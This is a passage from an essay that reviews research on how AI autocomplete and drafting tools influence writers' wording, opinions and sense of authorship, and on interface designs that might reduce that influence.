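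But knowing that they didn't write a text doesn't make people check it carefully. Fu's participants sent 26% of their replies exactly as GPT-3 drafted them and discarded the whole draft in only 2 of 120 cases. Abdulhai's heavy users could tell that their essays didn't sound like them but were satisfied anyway. So compared with sentence suggestions, full drafts may well have more effect on what people say but less on what they believe.

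That is a guess, because the evidence on beliefs is poor. Dhillon's participants reported how much they thought the assistant had influenced them, but people in the attitude experiments mostly failed to notice that the assistant had shifted their views.

Of the lengths tested here, sentence suggestions have the weakest case for convenience. Neither experiment found that they saved time, and in one they lowered quality. Both experiments used GPT-3 and made people choose from lists, so a current model offering one good inline completion should do better. Still, these results weaken the case that sentence completion saves time, and the best evidence for large savings comes from full drafts and from people who find typing physically hard.

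### When the writer wants the idea

Time saved may be the wrong measure of how longer suggestions help writers. When Buschek and colleagues asked what people liked about the suggested phrases, 22% mentioned inspiration and 15% mentioned efficiency. Several of Fu's participants liked having a starting point, and one wrote that it is "always easier to edit something than write it". People often ask colleagues for ideas, and few people think less of a letter because a friend suggested its best argument.

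This is a good reply to anyone who treats all steering as harmful. Suppose the resident is about to praise the plan to close her high street, and a suggestion mentions disabled drivers who need to park near the pharmacy. Her letter changes, perhaps even its stance. If she thinks about the point and decides it matters, she has learned something she would want to know.

The reply is weaker when she takes the idea just because it was suggested. A friend who suggests an argument usually knows her and can say why it matters, whereas the completion is a likely continuation of her text. She may accept it because it isn't wrong, as some of Bhat's interviewees did. Whether the idea helped her depends on whether she would still want it in the letter after thinking it over, and participants in these experiments weren't asked that.

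There is also less evidence that longer suggestions give writers new ideas than the enthusiasm for them implies. Fu's participants were neutral about whether the suggestions, either sentences or full drafts, had given them arguments they hadn't thought of. They accepted 60% of the suggestions they requested by highlighting a sentence in the constituent's letter, but only 37% of those that continued their own text. Highlighting a sentence gave GPT-3 more context, which may explain the difference, but it also meant that the writer had already decided what to answer.

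Writers can also get ideas from AI without having it write their sentences. The lighter users in Abdulhai's study mostly asked the chatbot for information or advice, or didn't use it at all. Their essays resembled those of people who had no AI, and they rated their own voice and creativity about as highly. But they chose to work that way, and may have had the firmest views to begin with.

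## Whether the freedom to refuse a suggestion is enough

A writer must press a key before a sentence-completion tool's suggestion enters her letter. She can edit or delete what she accepts, or turn the feature off, and in Word and Outlook it is now off by default. Books, editors and colleagues influence her too. A defender of long suggestions can therefore argue that she remains the author of everything she sends. On this view, length hardly matters, because she can ignore a twelve-word suggestion as easily as a single word.

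The argument that freedom to refuse is enough combines three claims: the writer can refuse a suggestion, she notices when one influences her, and she would endorse the result if she thought it over. Each claim needs its own evidence, because she could be free to refuse every suggestion and still not notice how they changed her writing, or she could notice and not mind.

### Refusing

Writers can refuse suggestions, and about a quarter of the people who wrote with the opinionated assistant in 2023 accepted none. Writers also value being able to refuse. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), participants felt more ownership of a text when the AI's contributions were optional, when they had the final say, and when they could switch the AI on and off. One said suggestions were like a pop-up window and left the text as much theirs as before.

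A writer who rejects a suggested sentence can still take up its idea. People also follow advice they know is unreliable. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 197 people to judge whether images of invented tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells. During half of the task, a supposed AI labelled each sample, and it was always wrong about samples in which 40% of the cells were dark. People who began without the AI misjudged 7% of those samples on their own and 37% once the labels appeared. Yet about four in five participants in the experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

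The other group started with the AI's labels and then worked without them. They misjudged 37% of samples of the same kind with the labels and 33% without, so removing the AI did not quickly undo its influence.

These people had no prior opinion about the tissue samples, and the AI was right about 30 of its 40 samples, so they had some reason to trust it. The resident writing about her high street would probably check a claim about the street more carefully. But the samples had a correct answer that people could see, whereas a suggested sentence only has to seem acceptable. The experiment is a reason to doubt that people will refuse bad suggestions just because they can.

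### Noticing

When the investor Stanley Druckenmiller was asked about a newspaper article he had written with AI, he said that it was his message and that he had rejected many of the AI's suggestions (Requarth, 2026, *Feels like thinking*). Requarth expects to hear this defence more often, and doubts that writers can always tell whether an idea was their own.

Experience doesn't necessarily help people resist influence. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment that gave estate agents listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the listed prices shifted their valuations as much as they shifted undergraduates'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it. Most of the writers Bhat's team interviewed likewise felt in control throughout. Noticing the influence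 may not be enough either, since warnings about the assistant's bias did not reduce the attitude shift in the 2026 experiment.

A writer may also notice a suggestion and later forget where the idea came from. Psychologists use the term cryptomnesia for mistaking a remembered idea for a new one of one's own. *Cryptomnesia*, a blog article from the Donders Institute, a Dutch neuroscience centre, attributes it to faulty source monitoring, the process of working out where a memory came from. People rely on clues such as the setting, what they saw, and any memory of the effort of thinking something up. These clues are weak when their own material closely resembles someone else's. In an older experiment by Joshua Landau and Richard Marsh, people alternated between producing their own puzzle solutions and copying material from the experimenter, and later often confused the two.

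*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same confusion after people had worked with AI. The study asked 184 people for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had produced the idea and the wording on their own or with AI. The table gives estimates of how often participants were right.

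| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |

Reactive writing is closest to the combination in which the chatbot supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence. In that case, participants did worse than chance, claiming the chatbot's idea as their own about six times out of ten. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

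People also made the opposite mistake. When they had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence, they credited the chatbot with the idea about a third of the time. They saw only the sentences in the second session, and they seem to have judged where an idea came from by the style of its sentence. When asked about their strategies, 58% mentioned writing style. The experiment therefore shows that people have trouble remembering the source of an idea separately from the source of its wording, not that they generally claim too much credit.

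The chatbot sat in a side panel, and participants had to paste its ideas into the form, which gave them a fairly distinctive event to remember. An inline completion leaves fewer clues because its grey text turns black once accepted and looks like everything else on the page. Zindulka and colleagues expect such blending to make sources harder to tell apart, but they did not test autocomplete or compare suggestion lengths. Still, a one-word suggestion would rarely contain an idea that a writer could later mistake for her own.

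### Endorsing

A writer who has forgotten where an argument came from may still be glad to have it in her letter. Some philosophers would consider that enough. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a person acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by. An addict who gives in to a craving he hates fails this test. Gerald Dworkin later similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's preferences and accept them or try to change them.

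Neither account requires an idea to start with the person who holds it. If the resident reads a suggested argument, thinks about it and decides that it belongs in her letter, she is as autonomous as if she had thought of it herself. This is an advantage of basing autonomy on endorsement, since almost everything people believe came partly from someone else.

But a suggestion can also influence the judgment she uses to endorse it. If an evening of suggestions about struggling shops has turned her against the closure, she will agree with her letter when she rereads it. Dworkin addressed such cases by adding a condition he called procedural independence, which rules out endorsement that results from manipulation or deception. In 1991 John Christman proposed looking instead at the history of a desire and asking whether the person would have resisted the way she acquired it if she had paid attention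 to the process.

The opinionated assistants in the experiments probably fail Christman's test for many people. A writer who learned that someone had secretly instructed her autocomplete to argue against the death penalty would have good reason to object, even if she now agreed with its arguments. Smart Compose is harder to judge because the same twelve words could pass or fail depending on their role in the text. She might not care that it offered her a common phrase, but she might be annoyed to find that her main argument was there because it was a likely continuation of her sentence.

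Researchers in the attitude experiments never asked participants whether they wanted to keep their new opinions. The closest evidence comes from participants in the 2026 study who learned of the assistant's bias right after writing. Their opinions stayed shifted, which could mean that they endorsed the change or that they couldn't undo it. Researchers could find out which by showing each participant her earlier answer, her new answer and the suggestions she had seen, then asking a week later which answer she preferred. The 2026 team already collected the earlier answers.

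Evidence from chatbots suggests that extreme losses of autonomy are rare. In a study of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude, Anthropic found potential for severe disempowerment in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. It defines severe disempowerment as an AI shaping someone's beliefs, values or actions so extensively that it fundamentally compromises their own judgment. In one of its examples of chatbot influence, a user sends a confrontational message exactly as the AI drafted it and may later regret it. A half-point change of opinion about standardised testing would fall far below the threshold, so the low rate is weak evidence about the milder steering that worries critics of autocomplete.

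### Who sets the options

The main objection to the argument from control is that a writer doesn't choose which ideas she sees. The resident can reject a sentence about the shops, but she didn't decide that the shops would come up. Bhat and colleagues call AI writing assistants "agenda-setting" technologies, borrowing a term from research on how news coverage affects which issues people think about.

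A defender can reply that this is true of any source. An editor decides which weaknesses to point out, and a colleague mentions whatever occurs to him. Even someone writing alone doesn't choose which memories come to mind. A writer arguably has more say over a completion than over a book, because the model continues her own text. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) uses the term "implicit control" for writers' feeling that they direct an AI through what they have already written. The feeling has some basis, since even the opinionated assistant of 2023 tended to follow writers who argued strongly.

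The reply shows that outside influence on a writer's options is normal, but not that every source is equivalent. The resident can ask for a colleague's opinion when she wants it, whereas a completion may appear while she is still working out her own. Her neighbours also have other colleagues to ask. If they all write with the same model instead, and it suggests the shops to each of them, the council will receive many letters about shops, even though every writer was free to refuse.

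The objection applies more strongly to sentences than to words. With three one-word buttons, twelve taps can produce up to $3^{12}$, or 531,441, different strings, while an inline completion of the same length offers only one. Most of those strings would be nonsense or near-duplicates, and a writer tapping quickly considers very few of them. Still, word prediction lets her change direction at every word, and the system then bases its next suggestions on her choice.

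### Changing when suggestions appear

A long suggestion works most like word prediction when the writer already knows what she wants to say. Designers can try to time suggestions for those moments. Participants in *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) liked the idea of suggestions arriving as they wrote if they were stuck, but not if they had a strong idea of their own. One wanted an assistant that would help with brainstorming and then "stay quiet".

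A button that requests a suggestion lets the writer choose whether to get one. Zhang and colleagues built an editor with such a button and had each participant write an email without AI, and a project proposal and a cover letter with it. On a seven-point scale, participants' sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Roughly 30% of the text in both the proposal and the cover letter came from the AI.

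Requesting suggestions doesn't preserve the feeling of ownership of writing alone. It might still be better than seeing them automatically, but the experiment had no group with automatic suggestions, and the three texts were of different kinds. A request button should prevent interruptions, but it may do less to prevent steering, because a writer is most likely to press it when she has run out of ideas and has no position of her own to compare with the suggestion.

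Having the writer write down her position first would deal with that problem, but the evidence for it is mixed. Qin's team found that people who listed three ideas before using GPT-4 produced ideas that were less like the model's. In Vicente and Matute's study, doing the task unaided first did not make people resist the faulty AI later, though the researchers had expected it to. But those people had practised on other samples rather than committing to an answer on the same question.

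The second 2026 attitude experiment comes closer to testing writers who already have a position, since its participants had stated their opinions weeks before they wrote, and their opinions still shifted. But ticking a box in a survey takes much less thought than writing out a position with reasons, and participants may have forgotten their answers. No published study appears to have asked people to write out their own argument immediately before an opinionated autocomplete started, then measured what they believed.

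A system could also show only the sentences it predicts with high confidence. This kind of filter weakened the effect of one-word suggestions on photo captions. Most of the remaining sentences would be stock phrases, which the writer was probably about to type. Sentence completion would then be much more like word prediction, but writers would lose most of its help with ideas.

### Changing what the writer has to decide

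Offering several suggestions at once lets the writer compare them, though it also slowed people down in the email experiment by Buschek's team. Florian Lehmann, Niklas Markert and colleagues tested how much choosing matters in *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*. Their 18 participants wrote birthday emails and holiday stories on their own phones, with text from GPT-2. In one version, people picked from a list of three phrases, each eight to twelve words long. In the other, the AI added a word every second until the writer stopped it. The table gives averages per text, except for the two ratings, which are medians.

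| | No AI | List of phrases | Continuous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses | 325 | 171 | 341 |
| Of which backspaces | 46 | 40 | 188 |
| Characters in the finished text | 260 | 340 | 338 |
| Felt like the author, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Felt the method influenced wording, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People felt more like the author when they chose phrases from a list than when they corrected continuous text, although they pressed half as many keys. With continuous text, more than half of their key presses deleted something. Most participants who preferred the list said it gave them more control.

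But they thought both versions had influenced their wording to the same degree, and texts written with either version were about 30% longer than texts written alone. Ten of the 18 agreed that the list had inspired them to write things they wouldn't normally have thought of, compared with nine for the continuous text. With so few people and such an old model, small differences could easily have gone undetected. The list clearly improved writers' feeling of authorship, but there is no sign that it reduced the suggestions' influence.

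The continuous version is also much closer to a default than an inline suggestion is, because the text keeps growing unless the writer stops it. It therefore does not count as word prediction just because it produces text one word at a time.

Arnold and Kim would keep the decision at each word with the writer, who types the AI's revision herself with predictive text. They suggest that designers could compare interfaces by an amplification ratio:

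$$A = \frac{\text{information in the system's output}}{\text{information in the writer's input}}$$

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Suppose a twelve-word sentence contains 60 bits. If the writer accepts it with a single yes-or-no decision, she contributes at most 1 bit, so the ratio of the sentence's bits to hers is at least 60. If at each word she chooses between three suggestion buttons and typing something else, she contributes up to 2 bits per word, or 24 in total, and the ratio can fall to 2.5. It falls only if she actually chooses, because someone who always taps the same button contributes almost nothing.

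Of all these designs, this one would bring sentence completion closest to word prediction. In Arnold and Kim's imagined example, a Wikipedia editor sees "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking" on the buttons, dislikes all three, and goes back to the article to work out what matters about its subject. So far, only Arnold, Kim and a few others have tried the design, and only informally.

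Inserting text word by word may not be enough, since the opinionated assistant of 2023 worked that way and writers' attitudes still shifted. If reading the suggested sentence steers writers, the text displayed must also be short. Arnold and Kim already show short phrases on their buttons, but they plan to add the longer phrase preview from 2016, which would weaken that protection.

An assistant can also ask questions and leave every sentence to the writer. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (*Supporting Without Taking Over*, 2026) had 401 people write a letter of thanks or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. About half saw inline completions when they paused for about one second. The others saw questions in a side panel, either on request or after 20 seconds without typing. One question asked how a friendship had "influenced or enhanced" the writer's experience of a hobby.

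When people divided ownership of the text between themselves and the AI, those who got questions gave themselves a larger share than those who got completions. The difference was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation, and the two groups rated their control over the text about equally. People found the completions easier to use, and some of those who got questions overlooked them. The questions also appeared later and further from the text than the completions did, so Bui and colleagues can't attribute the difference in ownership to the questions alone.

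A suggested question makes the writer compose her own claim, as word prediction does, but it can still determine her topic. "How will the shops manage without passing cars?" would direct the resident's attention to the shops about as well as a completed sentence would, though she could still decide that they will manage. Nobody appears to have compared how questions and completed sentences affect writers' opinions.

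### Changing how suggestions look and sound

Moving completions away from the cursor might make them easier to ignore and help writers remember that the AI wrote them, but this is also untested. The nearest evidence is about comments on a draft. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that writers felt more agency and ownership when the AI's comments were attached to the passages they concerned. This result may not apply to completions, because a comment's position shows the writer what it refers to, while a completion is ready-made text for the draft.

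A writing tool could also show writers how much the AI is influencing them. In a follow-up study, Welzel and Vincent showed participants how similar their text was to the AI's suggestions as they wrote. Participants used this display to monitor how much they were reusing and to decide when to paraphrase. Some also thought about how far they wanted the AI to shape their work, which is the kind of reflection that endorsement-based accounts of autonomy require. But paraphrasing can lower a similarity score while keeping the AI's idea.

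Suggestions in the writer's own style had the clearest measured benefit. For about half of their participants, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe five features of a writing sample, such as its tone and formality, and then imitate them. This raised participants' sense of ownership by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, nearly half of what using AI had taken away. Without this imitation, the cover-letter suggestions relied on stock phrases about an "innovative mindset", and some sounded more confident than the text around them.

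The same change increased the share of text that people took from the AI by about five percentage points. A writer who accepts more of the AI's text and feels more strongly that it is hers has not gained control over what it says. Zhang and colleagues did not measure opinions, so the extra text may have expressed only what people already meant. But imitating a writer's style does not make the claims in a suggestion her own, and it removes one of the clues that the words are not hers.
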